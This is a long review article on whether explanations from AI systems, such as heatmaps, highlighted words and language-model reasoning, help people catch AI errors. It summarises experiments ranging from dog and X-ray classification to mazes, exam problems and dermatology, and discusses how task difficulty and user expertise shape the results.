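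Another group saw the three training photographs of the predicted category that were most similar, by the network's measure, to the picture being classified. On everyday objects, this group reached 76.1% accuracy, significantly more than the Grad-CAM group. Unlike a heatmap, example photographs show what the category is supposed to look like. If the label is "lorikeet" but the birds in the examples have different colours from the one in the picture, the label is probably wrong. The advantage disappeared on the dogs, where the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one and accuracy dropped to 57.2%.

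Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, found a similar result for a harder judgement about familiar images. They asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most had help from a neural network whose average error on these faces was 8.5 years. Some also saw a heatmap, which usually highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. Two other groups saw deliberately poor heatmaps. One group's heatmaps came from a model that had learned to use the background, and the other's were random blobs around the edge of the picture.

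People guessing alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average. Seeing the model's estimate cut the error to 8.4 years. With the estimate and a proper heatmap, the error was 8.0 years, compared with 8.5 for the background heatmaps and 8.7 for the random ones. None of the heatmaps changed the error significantly compared with the estimate alone. Chu and colleagues had enough participants for a 93% chance of detecting a one-year effect, so a large benefit is unlikely, though a benefit of a few months is possible.

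Here too, the heatmap gave people information they did not need. Most adults know that wrinkles around the eyes are a sign of age. Estimating a person's age from those wrinkles is harder, and highlighting them does not help with that. Müller makes the same point, and adds that the few studies reporting benefits for ordinary image classification had compared heatmaps with random guessing or with randomly chosen parts of the image, not with the AI's answer alone.

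### Learning to tell categories apart

Heatmaps have done better as teaching material. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018), Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues taught crowd workers to tell apart five species of butterfly, three handwritten Chinese characters, or healthy retinas and two eye conditions. Learners classified 20 images and saw the correct answer after each. With the answer, some also saw a heatmap from a neural network that marked the areas characteristic of the correct category. All learners then classified 20 new images without help.

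The table shows average accuracy in that final test for learners who had studied randomly chosen images.

| Feedback during teaching | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Correct answer and heatmap | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |

With about 40 learners in each group, the two-point gain for butterflies could easily be chance. The gains of nearly 12 points for the scans and characters are less likely to be. Mac Aodha and colleagues also tested a system that chose which images to show as well as adding heatmaps. It raised accuracy on the retinal scans to 72.4%, but on the characters it did no better than random images without heatmaps, apparently because it picked a confusing example early on. Since those results combine the effects of image choice and heatmaps, comparing random images with and without heatmaps is a clearer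 test of whether heatmaps help.

This task suits heatmaps for the same reason as the leaf experiment. A beginner does not know where signs of disease appear on a retinal scan, but can see them once a heatmap points them out. The heatmaps here also always explained the correct answer, while a system that assists with real decisions will sometimes explain a wrong one.

### When the AI's output is wrong

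Across the studies he reviewed, Müller found that when people judge the model, heatmaps tend to help if the AI's output is wrong and to add little, or even do harm, if it is right. When people judge the image, heatmaps tend to help only if the output is right.

The first half of the pattern may arise because people expect a model to do well on images they find easy themselves. Someone asked to predict a classifier's label for a clear photograph of a husky will normally guess "husky". A heatmap can hardly improve that guess if the classifier labels the image correctly, but if it labels the husky a wolf, a heatmap highlighting the snow gives the person a reason to expect the mistake. The foxes are an exception, because their heatmaps look much the same whether the label is right or wrong.

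People judging an image use the heatmap as evidence about what it shows. If the AI is right, the highlighted area probably contains something relevant, but if it is wrong, the heatmap draws attention to whatever best supports the wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues' results show both effects. On unaltered dog photographs, the heatmap method that lowered overall accuracy made people more willing to accept any label, so they recognised more of the correct labels (79.0%, compared with 75.1% without a heatmap) but fewer of the wrong ones (32.5%, compared with 41.7%).

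Whether heatmaps appear to help can therefore depend on the mix of right and wrong outputs in an experiment. Nguyen and colleagues used the same participants' answers for the everyday photographs but recalculated the results to match ImageNet as a whole, where the network is right 73% of the time and usually confident. With that mix, the best heatmap group would be right 88.8% of the time and the group without heatmaps 84.8%. The benefit grew from almost nothing to four percentage points mainly because heatmaps encouraged people to accept correct labels, which now made up more of the total.

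In medicine, accepting too much can lead doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients. In 2019, Rory Sayres and colleagues had doctors grade images for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Müller reports that heatmaps made the doctors' diagnoses more accurate when the disease was present but led them to diagnose it in some normal eyes. One possible reason is that heatmap software often adjusts the colours separately for each image, as Chu and colleagues' software did, so even a healthy eye can have areas that look important.

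Müller's division of tasks is not always clear-cut. In one study, people matched a word to part of an image, which Müller classifies as a judgement about the image. In a very similar study, they accepted or rejected an AI's label, which he classifies as a judgement about the model. The reversal is a reasonable summary of the studies so far, but no experiment has shown it by changing only the task.

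### Why heatmaps helped factory inspectors

The strongest evidence for heatmaps comes from two preregistered experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 product images for missing, wrong or faulty components, with a picture of a faultless product beside each one. All of them saw an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), and workers in half of the conditions also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

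Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on defective products and accuracy on faultless ones (for the radiologists, X-rays with and without lesions). Heatmaps raised it from 88.6% to 96.3% among the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists. Both gains were statistically significant, and neither group took longer to decide.

The table compares these experiments with the two that found no benefit. The effect is the change from the comparison group to the group with heatmaps. For Nguyen and colleagues, the heatmap group is the one that saw Grad-CAM heatmaps.

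| Experiment | Decision | Comparison group saw | AI's performance on the test images | Effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, everyday photographs | Is the label right? | Label and confidence | Right on one third | 72.4% to 72.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dogs | Is the label right? | Label and confidence | Right on one third | 61.7% to 60.6% |
| Chu and colleagues | How old is this person? | Model's estimate | Wrong by 8.5 years on average | Error of 8.4 to 8.0 years |
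| Senoner and colleagues, factory | Is there a defect? | AI score | 95.6% balanced accuracy | 88.6% to 96.3% |
| Senoner and colleagues, X-rays | Is there a lesion? | AI score | 82.2% balanced accuracy | 79.1% to 83.8% |

Studies in which heatmaps helped differ from those in which they did not more in the task and the accuracy of the AI than in other respects. A weak comparison group cannot explain the positive results, since both of Senoner and colleagues' groups had the AI's score. Professional experience is not enough to explain them either, because Müller found that heatmaps usually failed to help medical experts and did not improve specialists' classification of sonar images of mines.

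Heatmaps helped the factory workers tell the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones. Workers with heatmaps followed 98.6% of the correct outputs and 3.1% of the wrong ones, compared with 93.5% and 13.6% for workers without them. The AI was right so often that workers would have done better just by accepting more of its output, but greater acceptance alone doesn't explain why they followed fewer of the wrong outputs. Of the workers with heatmaps, 73.1% outperformed the AI.

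The task probably made this possible. A circuit board has many small parts, and a worker with about five seconds per image cannot study each one. A heatmap narrows the search to one area, and the picture of the faultless product shows what should be there. If the AI has mistaken dust for a defect, the worker can compare the two pictures at that spot and overrule the AI. Nguyen and colleagues' participants had no such simple check for an unfamiliar breed of dog. But Senoner and colleagues gave every worker the picture of the faultless product, so they did not test how much of the benefit depended on it.

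The radiologists, by contrast, seem to have improved mostly because they relied more on an AI that was usually right. With heatmaps, they followed 82.1% of the AI's correct outputs, up from 72.4%, but they also followed 49.2% of its wrong ones, up from 42.3%. The gap between the two rates grew only slightly, from 30 to 33 percentage points.

Radiologists detected 90.4% of the lesions both with and without heatmaps, so the gain came from healthy lungs. The published averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy X-rays without heatmaps and 77% with them, while the AI alone cleared about 93%. Greater reliance on this AI therefore reduced false alarms, whereas heatmaps had increased them in the eye-disease experiment. An AI that raised more false alarms could have had the opposite effect.

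Müller's review could not determine whether heatmaps help people search for a target such as a defect, because the available studies had not separated the heatmap's effect from the AI's. It does cite many earlier studies of visual inspection in which correctly placed markers consistently improved performance, and the factory result fits those findings. In a quality-control experiment with simulated AI, however, people did worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation, and these highlights did more damage than any other kind of AI error tested.

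## Do explanations help more when the task is hard?

It depends on what makes the task hard. Explanations help most when an answer takes a lot of work to find but the explanation makes it quick to check, as with the way out of a large maze. They help less, and may do harm, when people cannot tell whether the answer is right even after studying the explanation. This can happen because people lack the necessary knowledge or because the available facts do not settle the question.

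### Three kinds of difficulty

Researchers call very different kinds of tasks "difficult." Some only take effort. Anyone who can trace a line with a finger can solve a large maze, given enough time. Others require knowledge that the user lacks. Most people can't tell whether a chest X-ray shows a lesion, however long they look, but a radiologist can. Other tasks involve outcomes that are uncertain for everyone. Nobody can establish today whether a borrower will repay a loan in five years, whatever their effort or expertise.

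Real decisions often combine these difficulties. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment may have to read a long file, know the disease well and guess how the patient will respond. An explanation can save the doctor some of the reading and may supply a missing piece of knowledge, but it cannot do much to improve the guess. Guo and colleagues proved that a computed explanation adds no information beyond the case and the model's output, so it cannot resolve what those leave uncertain.

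### Why people check some answers and not others

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice that people make, mostly without noticing, by weighing the effort each option takes against its benefits. Someone who sees an AI's answer can accept it at once, which takes no effort but leaves the AI's mistakes in place. Or they can solve the task themselves or check the AI's answer, which takes time and concentration and improves the result only when the AI is wrong.

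Suppose, for example, that an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a correct answer earns 50 cents, and checking always leads to the correct answer. Checking then earns a person an extra 10 cents per question on average (0.2 × 50), so it is worthwhile only if they would be willing to do it for less than 10 cents.

- Solving a large maze unaided feels like 30 cents' worth of effort, so people accept the AI's answer, mistakes included.
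- With an explanation that cuts the effort to 5 cents, they check the answer and catch the mistakes.
- With an explanation that itself takes 30 cents' worth of effort to follow, they go back to accepting the answer.
- In a tiny maze that takes 3 cents' worth of effort, they catch the mistakes with or without an explanation.

If this account is right, explanations should reduce overreliance more on harder tasks, as long as the explanations are easy to follow, and people should check more when a correct answer is worth more to them. The account may also explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. Judging whether a beer review is positive takes almost no effort, so the highlighted words in Bansal and colleagues' experiment saved people no work. Their law school questions were hard, but following the explanation took about as much work as answering the question. Similarly, guessing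 the calories in each ingredient of a meal and adding them up is no easier than guessing the total.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five maze-solving experiments with 731 crowd workers. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares, and each had four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit and was right for 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The main explanation was a coloured line from the start to the AI's exit. When the AI was wrong, the line ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

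The table shows how much more often people accepted wrong answers in the first condition named than in the second. The estimates appear to be log-odds, where zero means no difference.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone, against answer with coloured line | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Answer alone, against answer with coloured line | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
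| Answer alone, against answer with coloured line | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions, against coloured line | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions, against coloured line | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent, against bonus of 50 cents | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

In the large mazes, the coloured line clearly reduced overreliance. If someone accepted 60% of the AI's wrong answers without the line, a difference of 1.74 in log-odds would bring that down to about 21%. In an exploratory analysis, the line also made people's final answers more accurate.

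The results for the small and medium mazes are less conclusive than they look. Vasconcelos and colleagues used only small mazes that all six of their test solvers had got right, which left few mistakes for an explanation to prevent. For the medium mazes, the interval includes both no effect and a large one. However, people who saw only the AI's answer clearly accepted far more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Difficulty makes people rely more on the AI, so there is more overreliance for an explanation to correct when the task is hard.

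The form of the explanation mattered as much as the size of the maze. Another group got the same route in written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze step by step. At every maze size, this group accepted about as many wrong answers as people who had no explanation.

A small exploratory experiment tested forms of explanation that were even easier to check. For 16 people, the line stopped at the first wall it hit, and for another 15 it turned blue after crossing one. None of those 15 accepted a wrong answer. The result is less impressive than it seems. The group was very small, and software that can change a line's colour where it crosses a wall has already detected the mistake and could simply withhold the answer.

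To test the effect of rewards, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people a bonus of 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. The higher bonus reduced overreliance, which would bring the 60% in the earlier example down to about 37%. The coloured line, which was easy to follow, reduced overreliance more in the same experiment. Its effect of 2.47 would bring the 60% down to about 11%.

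The last experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for doing it with an explanation. The lower offer changed after each choice until the two options seemed about equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a coloured line in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a coloured line than for written directions. They gave up the most credits for the explanations that had reduced overreliance, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

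Mazes suit this account unusually well because the coloured line is a complete solution that anyone can check against the picture. A feature attribution for a loan decision only lists the factors that influenced it, and Vasconcelos and colleagues do not know whether their results extend to such explanations. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few methods for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task by hand, and suggests that "maybe we need to build some."

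### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that, in general, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. They compare good explanations to solutions of certain computer science problems that are very slow to solve but quick to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no connected points match can require an enormous search, but a person can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection.

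In support, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers and ask whether people with explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone. In five tasks they did, and Fok and Weld judge that the explanation let them verify the answer. These were the mazes, a trivia quiz, questions about Wikipedia articles, and two multiple-choice tests with interactive explanations. In 21 tasks, the explanation did not allow verification and people did not outperform both. In the other three, people with explanations outperformed both, but they also did so with just the AI's answer and its confidence.

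The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. A fairer test is Senoner and colleagues' later factory experiment, from 2024, in which workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone. Fok and Weld's table contains no heatmap that allows verification, but these workers could compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless product. The result therefore fits the rule, which depends on what the user can check rather than on the type of explanation. Fok and Weld make a similar point about text. One highlighted sentence from a trustworthy source is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence of praise doesn't show that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may take the praise back in the next paragraph.

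A small change to the maze task can stop users from verifying the AI's answer. Suppose that several exits are reachable and the AI has to pick the closest, drawing a line to its choice. Users can confirm that the line crosses no wall, but not that the exit is the closest, because that depends on routes the AI hasn't shown. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help but that showing the shortest route to every exit would, though nobody seems to have tested this.

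Even in the ordinary maze, checking the line can prove an answer right but can't prove it wrong. A line without gaps shows that the exit is reachable, while a line through a wall rules out only that route, and a different one might still lead to the same exit. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, a line through a wall always meant a wrong answer, but real systems sometimes give a right answer with a bad explanation. The user may then reject the answer by mistake, or have to solve the problem from scratch and save no time.

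### Language models' explanations of puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether fluent explanations from language models make answers easier to check on two kinds of reasoning problem. The first was a visual puzzle in which people see a grid of figures with one missing and choose from eight options the figure that completes the pattern.

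In one experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a language model released in 2025) or a heatmap from a neural network trained on such puzzles. The table combines the results for both kinds of explanation.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
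|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the AI's answer and an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points without changing confidence, while the explanation made participants more confident but no more accurate. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit from the explanation. But a second experiment, which gave each of five groups of 20 students a different form of support, also found no significant benefit from texts, heatmaps or probabilities over the AI's answer alone.

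An explanation therefore does not always help just because a task takes effort. These puzzles are hard to solve, but the explanations did not make the answers easy to check. A heatmap over the figures does not show the rule that connects them. A written explanation can give the rule, but the reader has to translate it back into shapes and positions, much as the maze solvers had to do with written directions.

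The second kind of problem supports this reading. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with GPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Students who saw only the answers got 48.5% right, and those who also read the model's explanations got 72.5%. The students who read explanations accepted more of the correct answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and replaced more of the wrong answers with the correct one (47.5% versus 27.5%). About 16 points of the 24-point gain came from accepting correct answers and 8 from fixing errors, so persuasion alone cannot account for it.

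Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written arguments because readers can check each step against the text of the question. But these explanations came from a much newer model than the one that explained the visual puzzles, and may simply have been better. Explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study, brought accuracy to only 55.5%, so matching the form of the explanation to the task is not the whole answer either.

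### Questions that the facts do not settle

Users cannot verify an AI's answer if the correct answer depends on information that neither they nor the AI has. Fok and Weld's example is predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Age and criminal record are related to the outcome but don't determine it, so an explanation that lists them cannot show whether the prediction is right. Explanations did not help with this task in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment.

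This kind of uncertainty also makes appropriate reliance harder to define. An AI might predict that two loan applicants with identical files will both repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately in one case and too much in the other, even though the officer had no way to tell the applicants apart. Fok and Weld propose asking instead whether people rely on the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are.

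A case can have a definite answer and still be uncertain if the user sees too little information to decide. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, such as physician and surgeon. A simple classifier, logistic regression, suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw which words had most influenced the suggestion. Every biography took about the same effort to read, but some made it harder to choose between plausible answers. Zhang and colleagues measured this difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. About 92% of people gave the same answer on the easiest biography, compared with about 47% on the hardest.

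With the biographies, difficulty had the opposite effect from the one in the mazes. On the easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights seemed to make people accept more wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that people can use such an explanation only if they already have a good idea of the answer. Suppose the classifier labels a surgeon a teacher because the biography mentions students. A reader who has noticed the word "operates" will see that "students" is a poor reason, but one who is unsure of the occupation has no better clue to compare it with.

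The evidence for this reversal is modest. The change with difficulty was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but it is based on only 14 biographies. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard and accounted for how people answered without AI, the highlights made no significant difference in any group.

Other research confirms that people handle AI advice less well under these conditions, but it does not test what explanations add. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) drew attention to the role of task complexity in decisions people make with AI. They followed this with *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2024), which compares diagnosis, where the answer already exists, with forecasting, where it does not exist yet. They found that on complex and uncertain tasks, people relied on the AI more but less appropriately, although they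 did not say they trusted it more.

Few teams have repeated experiments on explanations to see whether the results hold for more complex tasks. One exception is a series of replications on systems that recommend something to a group, such as a film for friends with different tastes. Nava Tintarev presented this work at a 2025 seminar, and the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus* by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, includes task complexity among the design choices Tintarev highlighted.

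### Problems that the user cannot solve

If people lack the knowledge to judge an answer, an explanation might teach them enough to do so, or it might only sound convincing. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, heatmaps did not help lay people judge labels for unfamiliar dog breeds, because highlighting a dog's head does not teach anyone what the breed looks like. Text can convey more. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether text explanations help people judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges.

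The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve such problems. Each judged whether eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a language model from 2025, were correct. Half of the answers were correct. Before seeing an answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem.

There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw arguments for the answer, written afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against it, also written afterwards. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

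| What participants saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 79.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Answer and arguments for it | 76.9 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 61.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

People who knew the solution did best without an explanation, since they could compare the AI's answer with their own. Those who could not solve the problem did better with every type of explanation, by 4.5 to 12.2 percentage points. Even with the best explanation, though, they were wrong on about four answers in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing.

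These figures are rough. The column for people who knew the solution must include few judgements, because Palod and colleagues chose participants who would seldom know it. People also rated their own knowledge, and some who thought they knew the solution were probably mistaken. Seeing no explanation had an advantage of less than one point over seeing the summary, which could easily be chance.

The benefit depended on the type of explanation. Across all the problems, people who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the correct answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Arguments for the answer raised these figures to 74.0% and 58.0%. With arguments for and against it, people accepted 67.7% of the correct answers and only 46.9% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations mostly persuade people, while opposing arguments give them some help in spotting errors they could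 not have found themselves.

An explanation can make up for a little missing knowledge, but people who lack that knowledge are less able to notice when the explanation is wrong. In line with this, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that people trust misleading explanations more when the task is hard.

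## How does a user's expertise change what an explanation does?

In the few experiments that compare novices with experts, novices tend to change their minds more often after seeing an AI's advice and an explanation, whether the AI is right or wrong. This helps them when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong. It is much less clear whether experts use explanations to catch the AI's mistakes, because hardly any study has tested this directly.

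A user may have domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject of the decision, or expertise in AI. A radiologist has domain expertise in chest X-rays, while a data scientist may know exactly how SHAP computes its scores and still be unable to read an X-ray. Most of the evidence concerns domain expertise.

### Checking an explanation and learning from it

Domain experts might benefit more from explanations than lay people do, because they can check them. If a heatmap marks a shadow on a lung, a radiologist can judge whether the shadow is a tumour or part of a rib, while a lay person sees only that the AI has marked something. But experts might also benefit less because they have less to learn, since the radiologist had probably already noticed the shadow.

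Both accounts can be true, because they mostly apply to different cases. Learning from an explanation helps when the AI is right and the person would otherwise have rejected its answer, while checking helps when the AI is wrong. The invented figures below show what this could look like for a question with two possible answers. As before, *f* is how often someone follows the AI when it is right, and *w* is how often they follow it when it is wrong. Each cell gives the value without an explanation, then with one.

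| | *f* | *w* | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Expert | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.84 |

With the better AI, the beginner gains nine points from explanations and the expert about three. With the worse AI, the beginner gains nothing and the expert gains four. Experiments with a very accurate AI will therefore tend to show that beginners benefit more, and if the AI never makes a mistake, they cannot show whether experts would catch one.

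### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, studied domain expertise by giving similar groups of people two prediction tasks, one on a subject they knew something about and one on a subject they didn't. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject.

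Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand a model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Each participant judged 32 cases, answering once before seeing the model's prediction and once after. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw one type of explanation, which was either one of two kinds of feature attribution, similar past cases, or a counterfactual explanation.

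The explanations had very different effects on the two tasks. On the forest task, many of them achieved none of the three aims. On the reoffending task, a feature attribution that showed how each fact contributed to the prediction achieved more of those aims than the other explanations. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to use an explanation. For example, someone who doesn't know how altitude affects spruce trees can't tell whether the model gives altitude a sensible weight.

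However, the two tasks in this comparison differ in more than how much people know about them. For example, the trees already exist, but nobody can be sure whether a defendant will reoffend. People also rated their own knowledge, and feeling familiar with crime does not make someone good at predicting reoffending. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, people working without AI predicted reoffending correctly only about 64% of the time. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, researchers have to give the same cases to people with different levels of knowledge.

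### X-rays with correct advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often has to read chest X-rays but has little formal training in it. Each participant reviewed eight cases, and the analysis covered six of them. Each case had an X-ray, a short patient history and written advice that described the findings and named a diagnosis. For half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the area that had led to the diagnosis.

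With arrows, the non-radiologists' accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.042). The radiologists' accuracy was 3.4 points higher, which was not significant (p = 0.12). The two gains differ by only about two points, and a rough calculation from the published p-values gives that difference a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the experiment does not show that the arrows helped only the less expert group. Gaube and colleagues recruited fewer physicians than planned and acknowledge that they may have missed small effects, especially between the two groups.

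The radiologists also had less room to improve. Their accuracy reached 94.6% when they saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI, compared with 86.8% for the non-radiologists. On the one case that physicians found much harder than the rest, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably too. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may not usually need arrows because they already know where to look from the written findings. On this view, an explanation helps anyone who would otherwise miss something, which specialists do less often.

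All the advice in this experiment was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice. "Accuracy" here therefore measures only how often physicians accepted good advice, and the experiment could not detect overreliance. The same arrows might have made physicians accept wrong diagnoses more often. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice.

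The explanations were also better than those of most real systems, because a senior radiologist had drawn the arrows. Gaube and colleagues told about half of the physicians that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist. Arrows multiplied the odds of accepting the advice by 2.3 among physicians told it came from the radiologist and by about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57) among those told it came from an AI, though this difference could be due to chance. The result is therefore weaker evidence about explanations from an AI than the overall benefit of the arrows suggests.

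### When the AI is often wrong

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite situation, with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays and often check them for problems such as fractures. Each participant judged whether anything was wrong in three examinations, all of the arm or hand. They next saw a heatmap from a neural network and could change their answer. They then learned the network's diagnosis and its confidence, and could change their answer again.

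The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

| Participants and AI | Before any AI support | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
| Qualified radiographers, AI right | 50.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points between their first and last answers, compared with 4.3 for qualified radiographers. Even when the AI was right, the heatmap alone lowered students' accuracy, while the qualified radiographers improved slightly. Students said the heatmap had changed their minds 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the radiographers, a statistically significant difference.

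The accuracy figures are much less certain, because the AI was wrong on only nine examinations and results varied widely from one examination to the next. Rainey and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between students and qualified radiographers in any condition. Many participants looked at the X-rays on a phone or home computer, which may be why even the qualified group did little better than guessing. Everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so the experiment did not test what the heatmap adds for people who already know the AI's answer.

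A larger study of skin disease, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, had similar results. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw similar images, a heatmap or a plain-language explanation by a language model (MIT IMES, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which summarises the results, reports that lay people became more likely to defer to the AI when they saw the language model's explanations, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting the AI's mistakes. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, the department of the study's leader, Orson Xu, reports that the effect fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

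However, the lay people and the physicians did different tasks. The news site TechFeed reports that 623 lay people distinguished melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The 153 physicians and 320 medical students chose between conditions such as eczema and Lyme disease. Some of the difference between doctors and the public may therefore come from the images rather than medical training. TechFeed also reports that the written explanations worsened the physicians' performance, which is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts.

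Experience does not always protect people from bad advice. Ankolekar (2026) cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions drew radiologists reading mammograms towards the wrong diagnosis, whatever their level of experience. That result concerns the AI's suggestions, with or without explanations, but it is a reason not to assume that specialists will notice when an explanation supports a wrong answer.

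### More and less experienced dermatologists

Differences among specialists are harder to find than differences between specialists and everyone else. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, from assistants to clinic directors, as they each diagnosed 16 magnified photographs of skin, half showing melanomas and half showing moles. The dermatologists saw a neural network's diagnosis in both rounds of the study, and in one round they also saw an explanation that named the visual features behind the diagnosis and outlined them on the photograph. Dermatologists use the same features to recognise melanoma.

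The dermatologists' average accuracy was 79.9% with the diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). One photograph out of 16 is worth 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain of 2.8 points is less than half an extra correct answer per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

Practice could explain the gain, because all the dermatologists saw the photographs first with the diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with explanations. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, and they did not tell participants that the photographs were the same. But the dermatologists could have improved without remembering any images, for instance by getting used to the software or learning how far to trust the network. If half of them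 had started with the explanations, the researchers could have separated the benefit of practice from that of the explanations.

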